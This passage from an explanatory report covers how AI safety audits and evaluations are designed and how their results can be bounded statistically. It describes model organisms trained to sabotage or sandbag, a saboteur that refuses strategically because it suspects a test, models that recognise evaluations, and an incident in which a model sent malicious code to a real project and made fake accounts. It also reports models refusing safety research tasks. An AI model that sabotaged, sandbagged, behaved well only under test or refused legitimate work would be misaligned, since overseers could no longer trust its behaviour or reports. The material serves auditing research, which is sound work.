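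Extra tools could also make the audit worse. Petri is a program that puts a model through simulated situations and scores its behavior. When the agent could read summaries of Petri's transcripts, its overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. It detected models that defer to users who are wrong more often (41 of 64 runs, up from 17), but detected models that withhold information to protect animals less often (37 of 64, down from 60). Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents with these summaries questioned the model less and often followed leads from the summaries.

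An audit's average sensitivity is therefore a poor guide to how well it detects any particular kind of defect. To support a claim that its model has no secret loyalties, a developer needs to know how often the same audit catches models that have them. AuditBench cannot be used to measure a false-alarm rate, because every model in it has a planted defect and the agent is told to look for one. Allowing ten guesses also makes the success rates higher than they would be for an audit that must commit to one finding.

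### What auditors caught when the saboteurs did not hide

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial closest to a real pre-release audit. The researchers used five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three had learned to sabotage Anthropic's own work by deleting data, breaking code or giving unhelpful answers, and two were benign. The researchers ran Petri with the settings of a real audit and about 700 starting instructions, which produced about 2,100 transcripts. The researcher who normally reviews such audits then had two hours to judge the five models without knowing which were saboteurs.

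He identified all five models correctly. He estimated a probability above 97% that each saboteur was trying to sabotage the company, and below 50% for each benign model. On its own, the automated audit found only one of the three saboteurs, the one trained to do as much damage as possible.

The automated audit had almost always flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts. It lost this evidence when it averaged the scores and summarised thousands of conversations, many of which contained unrelated bad behaviour. The researcher recovered the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. A control that checked only whether Petri could recognise sabotage in a transcript, without applying the final decision rule, would have made the automated audit look far more sensitive than it was.

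The benign models made the task harder than it might be in practice, because they too behaved worse than the Sonnet 4.5 that customers use. Treutlein and colleagues say the automated audit would have succeeded on its own if the comparison had been with that model. The task was also too easy in one respect, because the saboteurs were supposed to target only Anthropic but also sabotaged some unrelated coding work, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them.

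"Overt" in the paper's title means that nobody trained the saboteurs to evade an audit, so the result does not cover models that do slightly worse work in ways that look like honest mistakes, models trained to hide their intentions, or models that notice an audit and behave well until it is over. One saboteur did come close to the last of these. When a simulated employee pressed it to release another model without permission, it reasoned that the request might be a test, and that refusing might earn it trust and more freedom for sabotage later. It refused, and an auditor who saw only the refusal would have counted it as good behaviour.

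### Sandbagging and the search for hidden ability

When a model fails a test of dangerous skills, evaluators must consider whether it is sandbagging. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether auditors could detect this. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, from the research organisation FAR.AI and from Anthropic.

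The red team supplied two sandbagging models and three benign ones, together with their results on tests of reasoning, coding, science, hacking and noughts and crosses. Each sandbagging model underperformed unless its input contained a particular trigger. With the trigger, it had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on one or more of the tests, to prove that it still had the ability. No benign model could score more than 5 points below the model it came from on any test in the game. Some models of both kinds behaved in odd but harmless ways.

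In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' activations. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. It did not learn its first-phase score between the phases. The table shows the team's estimated probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | Estimate without training | Estimate with training allowed |
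|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

If anything above 50% counts as an accusation, the blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Coin tosses would get 2.5 right on average. Cedar was one of the two sandbaggers, but after the first phase the team wrote that it was "the only model that should be deployed".

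The team caught one of the two sandbaggers in each phase, Oak in the first and Cedar in the second. Its overall score improved because it cleared Maple in the second phase, which reduced the false alarms from all three benign models to two. Without benign models, the trial would have revealed neither the false alarms nor the improvement.

Training a model on a single correct demonstration of the task was the most useful technique. It restored full performance in both sandbaggers, although the researchers found this for Oak only after the game, because the blue team had run out of time. It also raised the scores of some benign models, so a higher score does not prove that a model was sandbagging.

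An evaluator who wants to know what a model can do may not need that proof. If a hacking score is low, they can train the model on a correct demonstration and test it again. If the score jumps, the first result was an underestimate, whatever the reason. If it stays low, sandbagging becomes a less likely explanation. How much less likely is uncertain, because Taylor and colleagues warn that underperformance tied to a trigger may be easier to undo than sandbagging a model has worked out for itself. UK AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* adds that the method may not be feasible for open-ended tasks, where it is hard to demonstrate a perfect answer, and that outside testers often lack the access needed to train a model.

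### How far a result on organisms applies to a real model

These trials involve so few models that even a perfect score leaves much uncertainty. The intervals below are exact 95% binomial intervals, which treat the models in each trial as independent draws from some larger population.

| Trial | Defective models caught | Interval | Benign models flagged | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt saboteurs, human with automated audit | 3 of 3 | 29% to 100% | 0 of 2 | 0% to 84% |
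| Sandbagging, without training | 1 of 2 | 1% to 99% | 3 of 3 | 29% to 100% |
| Sandbagging, with training | 1 of 2 | 1% to 99% | 2 of 3 | 9% to 99% |

To show with 95% confidence that an audit catches at least 80% of such models, auditors would have to catch 14 out of 14. To show that it catches at least 90%, they would have to catch 29 out of 29. Repeating the audit on the same model doesn't reduce the number of models needed, because it only shows how consistently the auditors catch one defect, not how often they would catch others.

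Testing more organisms would narrow the intervals, but real models may differ from all of them. Accidental defects could be harder to find than planted ones. Researchers usually make an organism by briefly training a model on one narrow subject, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier evidence that this changes a small and fairly readable part of the network. A defect that developed over the whole of training might not produce such a small, readable change.

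In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this concern. They planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in two models with about a billion parameters each. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that every version of a quirk appeared about equally often. They then tried to find the quirks with tools that read a model's activations.

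The results varied widely between versions that behaved almost alike. The most realistic training method, which mixed the quirk into the data of a normal training stage, often produced the models that were hardest to interpret. Other models learned a quirk by copying the outputs of another quirky model. One tool, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, identified the quirk in these copies 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% in the models trained directly. Repeating the training with the data in a different order made little difference for the one quirk the researchers checked, so chance in training probably doesn't explain the gaps.

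Planted defects can also be harder to find than natural ones. In the sandbagging game, the red team trained the underperformance directly into the models, so they never had to reason about when to fail. UK AISI suggests that a truly deceptive model would probably need to reason about this, and that reasoning could reveal the deception. An organism can also be hard to audit because training has damaged it. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes one that had learned to give one-word answers about whether to buy a car. When asked to explain a decision, it produced nothing, so the auditors had less evidence to examine.

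Wang and colleagues then audited 163 versions of Llama-3.1-8B they had trained to make biased medical decisions, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. They asked whether the audit worked better on organisms that had stayed close to the original model. The audit revealed more about the racial bias in organisms that had kept more of their medical knowledge, but less about a gender bias in those that had kept more of their general conversational ability. They stress that these are correlations. They also reanalysed 19 of the organisms from *The Model Organism Lottery* and found that one tool, which translates activations into words, worked better on those closest to the original model.

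That finding can be consistent with Szablewski and colleagues' result that realistic training often made quirks harder to read, because the two groups mean different things by realism. Szablewski and colleagues looked at how the defect got into the model, while the other group looked at how normal the finished model is. The effect of realistic training was also clearest with tools other than the one used in the reanalysis. Both groups used small models, and neither planted anything as complex as strategic sabotage.

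An audit's sensitivity to planted defects could be higher or lower than its sensitivity to natural ones. Nobody knows which, so there is no standard correction for the difference. Auditors can plant the defect in several ways and report the range of sensitivities. If the audit catches 50% of defects planted one way and 20% of those planted another, the cautious figure to report with a negative result is 20%, though the sensitivity to a natural defect could still fall outside the range.

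### When a model recognises the audit

Evaluation awareness creates a problem that varying the training method may not solve. Suppose a model organism sabotages work no matter how likely it estimates a test to be, but the model under audit sabotages only when it estimates that a test is very unlikely. Results on the model organism, which serves as the positive control, will then overstate the audit's sensitivity to sabotage by the model under audit.

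The size of this effect depends on how often the model suspects a test. Suppose a model would sabotage 5% of tasks when it suspects nothing and none when it does. If it never suspects a test, 100 independent runs have a 99% chance of producing at least one act of sabotage. If it is suspicious in 36% of runs, the chance is still 96%, but at 90% it falls to 39%. If a reliable clue lets the model recognise the audit every time, the chance is zero however many runs the auditors add.

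Auditors usually estimate evaluation awareness by looking in a model's reasoning or answers for remarks about being tested. This gives a minimum, since a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) ran 320 automated audits per model, dropped those that a judge rated as evaluation-aware or otherwise faulty, and calculated the rate of clear violations among the rest. This removes runs in which suspicion may have improved the model's behaviour, but keeps those in which the model suspected a test without saying so. It also removes any violation that a model committed after remarking that the situation was a test.

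An incident in July 2026 shows why such violations matter. During a cybersecurity evaluation by UK AISI, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project run by a real person unconnected to the test, and created fake accounts to press for the code's approval. The model had described its targets as simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, reconstructed the situation in a safe simulation and found that the model often used invalid arguments to conclude that its targets were simulated. The model also continued to attack in versions of the scenario where it said, if asked directly, that an attack would hurt real people.

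Believing that a situation is artificial can therefore make a model behave worse. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of a defect even when the model says it is in a simulation. But they also found that models generally did not attack when they suspected their alignment was being tested, which may partly explain why a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, did better. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the reconstruction because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

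A model's suspicion that it is being tested thus weakens a negative result more than a positive one. A model that misbehaves while suspecting a test has still misbehaved, and it may do the same in real use if it wrongly suspects a test there. Good behaviour under suspicion is much weaker evidence of how the model would behave when it suspects nothing. Auditors who drop the runs in which the model suspected a test should report how many they dropped and what happened in them.

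### UK AISI's search for research sabotage

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports a negative result that involves all of these difficulties. The researchers tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research, and found no confirmed case in Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 or a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5.

Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company. Its tasks included reducing another model's tendency to preserve itself and generating training data to change a model's values. In some scenarios, the work would alter the tested model itself. A second model, using a modified version of Petri, played the users and invented the results of the assistant's actions. A judge then looked for deliberately poor work.

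The judge flagged a small share of the transcripts. People reviewed some of these and found only false alarms, mostly cases where the model had reasonably justified a choice that wasn't the best one. Reviewing only flagged transcripts cannot reveal sabotage that the judge missed. Souly and colleagues write that the judge was hard to tune because they had no confirmed sabotage to tune it on. They could have obtained some by running a model organism known to sabotage through the test, but they did not.

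Refusals reduced the amount of evidence. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often declined the safety research tasks, sometimes saying that a model should not help to train itself or that they were uncomfortable with the aim of the research. A model that refuses openly hasn't sabotaged anything, but it also hasn't shown how it would do the work, so only the tasks it attempted count as evidence for a negative result. After a refusal, the model running the test could go back and try a different approach.

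The two models that refused most also mentioned more often that they might be in a test. Across the scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% of cases without extended reasoning and 36.3% with it, and the early Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% and 17.1%. These counts include passing remarks, and the models often went on to treat the situation as real. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but this is weak evidence that it suspected nothing, because UK AISI could not see its full reasoning and the model wrote little while using tools.

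Souly and colleagues worked hard to make the simulation realistic, and on ordinary coding tasks even the best model could pick the simulated transcript out of a pair only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But models could distinguish the sabotage scenarios from real use, often because the tasks were so unusually sensitive. Souly and colleagues argue that this suspicion need not invalidate a test, because a model given the same tasks in real use would be equally suspicious and might behave the same way. This argument is reasonable if a company gives its models such tasks only occasionally, but weaker if the tasks become routine, because a model could then learn that they are usually real.

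Of the four models, the evidence is strongest for Opus 4.1, which refused much less and mentioned tests less often than the other two Claude models, and whose full reasoning was open to inspection. The evidence is weaker for Sonnet 4.5, which refused often and was the most suspicious of being tested.

For all four, the result supports the claim that UK AISI looked for sabotage in these scenarios and confirmed none. It also gives some reason to doubt that the models openly and frequently sabotage this kind of work. Anthropic's trial supports the second conclusion indirectly, because a person reading Petri transcripts caught all three overt saboteurs, which were versions of Sonnet 4.5. But that trial used other scenarios and another reviewer, so its success rate doesn't carry over to UK AISI's test. Neither study gives much reason to rule out that a model sabotages subtly, or only when it is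 confident it won't be caught. Souly and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call their findings on Opus 4.5 initial evidence.

UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* later tested four other models, Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and found no unprompted sabotage in 297 scenarios. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused, which removes one of the earlier weaknesses. Evaluation awareness remains a problem because all four models could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked.

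The new round also included a test in which a model takes over a task after an earlier assistant has begun to sabotage it. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. These cases are closer to a positive control than anything in the first round, because they show that UK AISI's methods can detect at least some sabotage of this kind. They do not show how much the methods miss, or whether a model inclined to sabotage would start doing so in the unprompted scenarios.

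## Bounding a rate when few or no events are seen

UK AISI found no unprompted sabotage in 297 scenarios. This result limits how high the true rate could plausibly be, but it doesn't show that the rate is zero. If the scenarios were independent and UK AISI's methods missed nothing, zero in 297 would put the rate of sabotage in such scenarios below about 1%, at 95% confidence.

### The upper bound after a clean result

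Suppose that each of n replies has the same probability p of being harmful, independently of the others. The chance that all n are harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. If all n are harmless, the 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. At any higher rate, this result would be less likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 520 prompts, the formula gives the bound of 0.57% mentioned earlier. Kaur calculates a bound of 0.14%, or one in 701, for 2,100 prompts. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three. The shortcut gives 0.58% for 520 prompts, but it is less accurate for very small tests. With ten trials it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

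Some evaluators report a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. The upper limit is then 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or 0.71% for 520 prompts, so evaluators should state which kind of bound they are reporting.

The 95% means that if many evaluators ran tests of a fixed size and calculated the bound this way, at least 95% of their bounds would be at or above the true rate. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) uses the formula to bound the false-alarm rate of a detector for AI-written text, and warns that the bound does not give the probability that the rate is low or predict that no errors will occur. At a rate just under 0.57%, a model would still give almost 5,700 harmful replies per million requests.

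When the evaluator sees k harmful replies, the same reasoning gives the Clopper-Pearson bound, the rate at which k or fewer harmful replies would occur 5% of the time. It has no simple formula for k above zero, but statistical software can compute it as the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. For 520 prompts, the bound rises from 0.57% with no harmful replies to 0.91% with one and 1.21% with two. For the 4 of 328 prompts in the Claude 2 model card, Kaur calculates a two-sided 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%.

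The lower limit is less useful for rare harms. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the Clopper-Pearson method often gives a lower limit of zero, because a rare harm may not appear without an enormous number of samples.

Tests that find nothing can support very different upper bounds on a rate. In *No indication of Coxiella burnetii infection in Norwegian farmed ruminants*, every animal sample tested negative for antibodies to the bacterium that causes Q fever. The upper limit on the share of infected herds was 0.12% for dairy cattle, 1.2% for goats, 10% for sheep and 12% for beef cattle. Reporting only that every sample was negative would have hidden the roughly hundredfold difference between the limits for dairy and beef herds. *Surveillance of Wild Birds for Avian Influenza Virus* recommends that all studies with negative findings report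 the highest prevalence they could have missed.

### A test for absence

Evaluators often have to decide whether a rate is below a threshold. The usual significance test is badly suited to this because it starts by assuming there is no effect. A tiny study would rarely reject that assumption, so a developer could avoid rejection by collecting very little data.

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) reverses the burden of proof. Its null hypothesis is that the model shows the capability at or above a threshold rate p₀, and the evaluator needs enough evidence to reject it. If the model succeeds k times in n independent trials, the p-value is the chance of k or fewer successes at a true rate of exactly p₀. With no successes, this is (1 − p₀)ⁿ. For 520 trials without a success and a threshold of 1%, the p-value is 0.5%, so the evaluator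 can conclude that the rate is below 1%. The test rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level whenever the one-sided 95% upper bound on the rate is below the threshold.

Veterinary epidemiologists use the same null hypothesis to show that a region is free from an infection. They choose a "design prevalence", the lowest level of infection they want to rule out, and calculate how likely they would be to find nothing if the infection were that common (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024, *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*).

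After 100 clean trials, the upper bound is 3%, so the evaluator can't conclude that the rate is below 1%, but has no evidence that it is above 1% either. Failing to reject the null hypothesis therefore does not show that the capability is present. The veterinary method in *Monitoring Pathogens in Free-Living Large Herbivores in a Nature Reserve* has a category for this outcome, in which the evidence is insufficient to conclude that the animals are free from infection.

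The power curve gives the chance of passing the test at each true rate. The table below uses the binomial formula with a threshold of 1% and assumes the judge makes no mistakes.

| Prompts | Harmful replies allowed | Pass at true rate 0.1% | Pass at 0.2% | Pass at 0.5% | Pass at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 74% | 55% | 22% | 5% |
| 520 | 1 | 90% | 72% | 27% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 4 | over 99% | 95% | 44% | 3% |

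All three tests are unlikely to pass a model with a 1% harm rate. But with 299 prompts, a model with a 0.1% harm rate still fails about a quarter of the time. The larger tests allow a few harmful replies, so they pass more of the models whose harm rate is below 1%.

With fewer than 299 prompts, no result could support a claim that the rate is below 1%, because even seeing no events gives an upper bound above 1%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. Their criticism concerns the strength of the evidence, and the models may still have lacked the capabilities.

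### Stopping early

These tests work only if the evaluator fixes the number of prompts in advance. Suppose an evaluator stops at 299 prompts and passes the model if all the replies are harmless. If not, they continue to 473 prompts and allow one harmful reply in total, and if the model still fails, they continue to 628 and allow two. Each rule alone would pass a model with a 1% harm rate at most 5% of the time, but together they would pass it about 9% of the time.

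Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive a version of Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test that lets the evaluator check the results after every reply. The evaluator chooses a second rate, p₁, well below the threshold, p₀, and tracks how much more likely the results so far would be at p₁ than at p₀. To keep error rates at or below 5%, the evaluator concludes that the rate is below the threshold when this ratio reaches 20 and abandons the claim if it falls to 1/20.

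With p₀ at 1% and p₁ at 0.1%, each harmless reply multiplies the ratio by about 1.009, and each harmful reply divides it by ten. A run with no harmful replies ends after 332 prompts, and a successful run with one harmful reply ends after 587. If the true rate is 0.1%, the test takes about 420 prompts on average, whereas a fixed-size test needs 628 to keep both error rates below 5%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report average savings of up to 40% when the capability is absent.

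The saving depends on the choice of p₁. If the evaluator chose 0.5%, a clean run would have to continue for 595 prompts, because results at 0.5% and 1% are harder to tell apart. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) raises this problem in testing driver-assistance systems, where an earlier proposal derived its alternative rate by an arbitrary method that strongly affected the amount of driving required. Evaluators should therefore choose p₁ before testing and explain their choice.

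### How far a clean result should change a belief

An upper bound limits the rate, but a regulator may also want to know how much less likely a model is to be dangerous after a clean result. Kaur's evidential ceiling limits this change. It is the largest factor by which one result can change the odds that a model is dangerous rather than acceptable, on a given testing budget. For a fixed set of prompts, the most reassuring result is zero harmful replies, so the ceiling on reassurance is that result's likelihood ratio, the chance that a dangerous model produces it divided by the chance that an acceptable model does. A ratio of 1 means the result provides no evidence.

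In most of Kaur's examples, the acceptable model has half the harm rate of the dangerous one. A clean result on 520 prompts is then about 0.07 times as likely from the dangerous model as from the acceptable one if the dangerous rate is 1%, but 0.77 times as likely if it is 0.1%. As the harm becomes rarer, both models almost always give a clean result, so this ratio approaches 1.

Kaur's sample sizes for different standards of evidence show how quickly the required test grows.

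| Standard for a clean result | Dangerous rate 1% | Dangerous rate 0.1% | Dangerous rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model at this rate has less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Odds of danger fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Odds of danger fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The first row limits what Kaur calls false certification, in which a model with the harm rate in question gives no harmful replies. The other rows also depend on how often an acceptable model would pass. If the acceptable model never gave harmful replies, a clean result would provide about twice as much evidence on a logarithmic scale, so these rows would need about half as many prompts. An evaluator who uses this method therefore has to justify both the acceptable rate and the dangerous one.

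The standard of evidence should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Kaur considers a regulator who starts with even odds that a model is unsafe and thinks releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The regulator should allow release only if the odds of danger fall a hundredfold. At a dangerous rate of 1%, that takes 915 clean prompts, which is feasible. At 0.01%, it takes more than 92,000.

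Kaur takes 100,000 independent prompts as the practical limit. If the dangerous rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even a clean result on that many prompts would not halve the odds. Kaur argues that for harms this rare, developers should stop enlarging the benchmark and rely on other kinds of evidence, but does not claim that any particular harm is this rare. A more sensitive scoring rule could also help, because it might raise the measurable rate by counting harmful behaviour that the old rule missed.

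A clean result can be stronger evidence than a single harmful reply. With 520 prompts and an acceptable rate set at half the dangerous one, the two are equally strong when the dangerous rate is 0.133%. The clean result moves the odds further only when the dangerous rate is higher than that.

### Why attack success is a poor measure

In these calculations, fixed lists of prompts provide weak evidence because they elicit harm from a dangerous model only slightly more often than from an acceptable one. A skilled tester may distinguish the two much better. Kaur calculates that at a dangerous rate of 0.1%, a fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence as one failed campaign, if such campaigns succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones.

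Red teams often report only the attack success rate, which doesn't measure how well an attack separates dangerous models from acceptable ones. Suppose that one campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones, and another succeeds against 50% and 5%. The first has the higher success rate, but when it fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by only a third, compared with nearly half when the second fails.

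The evaluator therefore needs to run the campaign on models known to be acceptable as well as on models known to be dangerous. Kaur considers the success rate harder to estimate for acceptable models, since someone has to establish that they are acceptable. If the evaluator can only show that this rate is below some limit, using the limit as the rate gives a cautious estimate of how strong the evidence is.

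### Eight evaluation suites

Kaur compared the sizes of eight widely used evaluation suites with these requirements. Seven have at least the 299 prompts needed to keep the risk of false certification below 5% at a harm rate of 1%; XSTest has 250. None has the 2,995 needed at a rate of 0.1%. At that rate, a model would get a clean result 73% of the time on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, and 12% of the time on the largest suite in the audit, a 2,100-question part of SafetyBench.

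The suites do worse at comparing two models. Kaur simulated comparing models with harm rates of 1% and 0.5%. The chance of finding a statistically significant difference ranged from 14.9% with XSTest to 59.3% with SafetyBench, and was 22.6% with AdvBench. An 80% chance would require about 3,679 prompts for each model. A suite can therefore be large enough to show that one model's harm rate is below 1% but too small to show that a new version has half the old one's harm rate.

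The audit does not assess the quality of the prompts, because Kaur took only each suite's size. The harm rates are assumptions, and the suites do not all measure the same thing. Kaur notes that XSTest's 250 prompts are safe requests that test whether a model refuses too much, and that SafetyBench asks multiple-choice questions. A clean result on either would not directly support a claim about harmful replies, however many questions it contained. The audit's best-supported finding is that public suites are far too small to rule out rare harms through clean results alone.

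### Prompts that come in families

The bounds so far treat the prompts as independent, but test designers often write a few dozen templates and then produce variations of each. If a model refuses one version of a request, it will probably refuse the others, so ten variations provide less evidence than ten unrelated prompts.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. If the 520 prompts consisted of 52 families of ten with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect would be 1.9 and the effective sample size about 274.

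Even a very small correlation matters when the families are large. *Antibiotic rotation strategies to reduce antimicrobial resistance in Gram-negative bacteria* describes the plan for a trial in intensive care units, which assumed a correlation of 0.01 between patients in the same unit. With 135 samples from each unit, that correlation raised the number of patients needed in each arm from 392 to 921.

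A beta-binomial model, which allows the harm rate to vary between families, is a better choice than putting the effective sample size into the formula for zero events. Kaur advises against using the effective sample size this way because the design effect describes variance, and the Clopper-Pearson method needs a count of real, independent trials. For the same 52 families and the same correlation, the beta-binomial model gives an upper bound of about 0.82%, compared with 1.1% using the effective sample size of 274 prompts and 0.57% for independent prompts. If every prompt in a family always produced the same result, the test would amount to 52 trials and the bound would be 5.6%.

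An evaluator who sees no harmful replies cannot estimate the correlation from the results, because the estimate depends on how harmful replies cluster. They can estimate it from another source, such as a weaker model that gives harmful replies to some of the same prompts, or else report the bound for a range of plausible correlations.

### From the test prompts to real use

Even a very tight bound applies only to prompts like those in the test. A model might give harmful replies only to requests written as computer code. If the test contains no such requests, it will find no harmful replies, however many prompts it includes. If most real users write that way, most real replies could be harmful. Kaur states formally that the test bounds the average harm over the test distribution, but doesn't bound the average harm in use without an assumption that links the test distribution to the distribution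 in use.

Kaur compared the wording of two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with that of 9,089 queries from a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the users' queries. This shows that the benchmarks do not represent ordinary use, which their designers never intended them to do. They could still resemble real attackers' requests, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of such requests to compare them with.

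Barnett and Thiergart argue that developers should state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations as part of a safety case. An assumption that links the test to real use can be precise enough to calculate with. If no kind of request is more than five times as common in use as in the test, the harm rate in use is at most five times the rate in the test, so a bound of 0.57% becomes 2.9%. If instead 10% of real requests are of kinds that the test never sampled, and the rest follow the test distribution, the bound on the overall harm rate rises to 10.5%, with 10 percentage points coming from the untested requests because all of them could result in harm.

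Evaluators can also test in several environments separately, such as different languages or sets of tools. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, study when a finite number of tests can support a guarantee that holds in every environment in a set. They find that the number of tests required depends on a mathematical measure of how spread out the environments are.

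### When the instrument misses some cases

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends checking any claim that a treatment caused no harm by asking how thorough the methods for detecting harm were, and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. The bounds above deal only with sample size. An evaluator who has run positive controls can also allow for harmful replies that the instrument missed.

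In an invented example, an evaluator sends a model 520 prompts, and the instrument flags none of the replies. The evaluator has also tested the instrument on ten harmful replies as positive controls, and it caught six.

Let p be the true rate of harmful replies. The instrument flags replies at the rate

p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

The first term is correctly flagged harm and the second is false alarms. The second term can't be negative, so the flag rate is at least p × sensitivity, and p is at most the flag rate divided by the sensitivity. Neither rate is known exactly, so the evaluator uses an upper bound on the flag rate and a lower bound on the sensitivity.

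With zero flags in 520 replies, the 97.5% upper bound on the flag rate is 0.71%. The instrument caught six of ten controls, so the 97.5% lower bound on its sensitivity is 26%, the value at which it would catch six or more only 2.5% of the time. Dividing 0.71% by 0.26 gives an upper bound of about 2.7% on the rate of harmful replies.

Each of the two bounds has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that either is wrong is at most 5%, and the combined result has at least 95% confidence. This follows from the union bound, which holds even if the two errors are related. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses the same reasoning to combine Clopper-Pearson bounds for several candidate judge prompts.

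Assuming perfect sensitivity would have given a bound of 0.57%, nearly five times lower. Dividing 0.57% by the observed sensitivity of 60% to correct for the misses gives 0.96%, just below the 1% threshold, but this treats a sensitivity estimated from ten controls as exact. With that uncertainty included, the test does not support a claim that the rate is below 1%, even though the instrument flagged nothing.

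Researchers in other fields make similar corrections. *Upper limits based on "loudest" events* describes an early search for gravitational waves from pairs of dense stars. The search software detected only 33% of such events at the relevant signal strength, and the upper limit on their rate accounted for this. Veterinarians often build the sensitivity into the sample size. If a fraction p of animals is infected, the chance of at least one positive among n tests is 1 − (1 − p × sensitivity)ⁿ. *Use of trachea-bronchial swab qPCR testing to confirm Mycoplasma hyopneumoniae seropositivity* reports a study that collected 162 samples to rule out a lung infection in more than 2.5% of a pig herd, assuming the test was 75% sensitive. With a perfect test, about 119 samples would have been enough. The researchers treated the 75% as known, which the evaluator with ten controls cannot do.

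More positive controls can improve the bound without more testing of the model. In the table, the clean result on 520 prompts stays the same and only the controls change.

| Positive controls caught | Lower bound on sensitivity | Upper bound on harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | no useful bound |
| 6 of 10 | 26% | 2.7% |
| 60 of 100 | 50% | 1.4% |
| 10 of 10 | 69% | 1.02% |
| 30 of 30 | 88% | 0.80% |

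Even if the instrument caught all ten controls, the bound would still be slightly above 1%. With the original result of six in ten, the evaluator would need about 1,400 clean replies to bring the bound below 1%. Producing and checking 30 harmful replies may take less work, but this would help only if the instrument caught nearly all of them.

The calculation assumes that the 520 prompts are independent draws from the population in the claim. If they come in families of related prompts, the bound on the flag rate has to allow for that. The calculation also assumes that the controls are independent and resemble the harmful replies this model would give in the test. If the evaluator chose ten blatant examples as controls but the model embeds its harmful instructions in stories, the real sensitivity could be far below 26%.

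The controls and the test must also use the same frozen instrument and the same unit. Here the unit is a reply in both, so the evaluator can divide one rate by the other. If the controls had instead been ten model organisms and an audit had caught six, the 60% would be the rate at which the audit catches defective models, and dividing a rate of flagged replies by it would be meaningless.

If the controls were harmful texts given directly to the judge, the bound covers only harmful replies that these prompts would elicit from the model.

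The evaluator does not need to know the specificity, because ignoring the possibility of false alarms can only make this bound more cautious. Once the instrument flags some replies, the bound may be too cautious, and a more accurate estimate of the harm rate also requires the specificity.

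## Reading a null difference between two groups

A bound on a model's rate of harmful replies cannot show whether access to the model makes people more dangerous, because some people would have succeeded at a harmful task without it. To measure that effect, known as uplift, researchers compare people who have the model with people who don't. If both groups do about equally well, researchers usually report "no significant difference", and readers easily take this to mean that the model didn't help.

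The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the model has no effect. It can be high because there is no effect or because the study is too small to reveal one. For example, in a study with ten people per group, if one person succeeds without the model and three succeed with it, the success rate has tripled, but the p-value is 0.58.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

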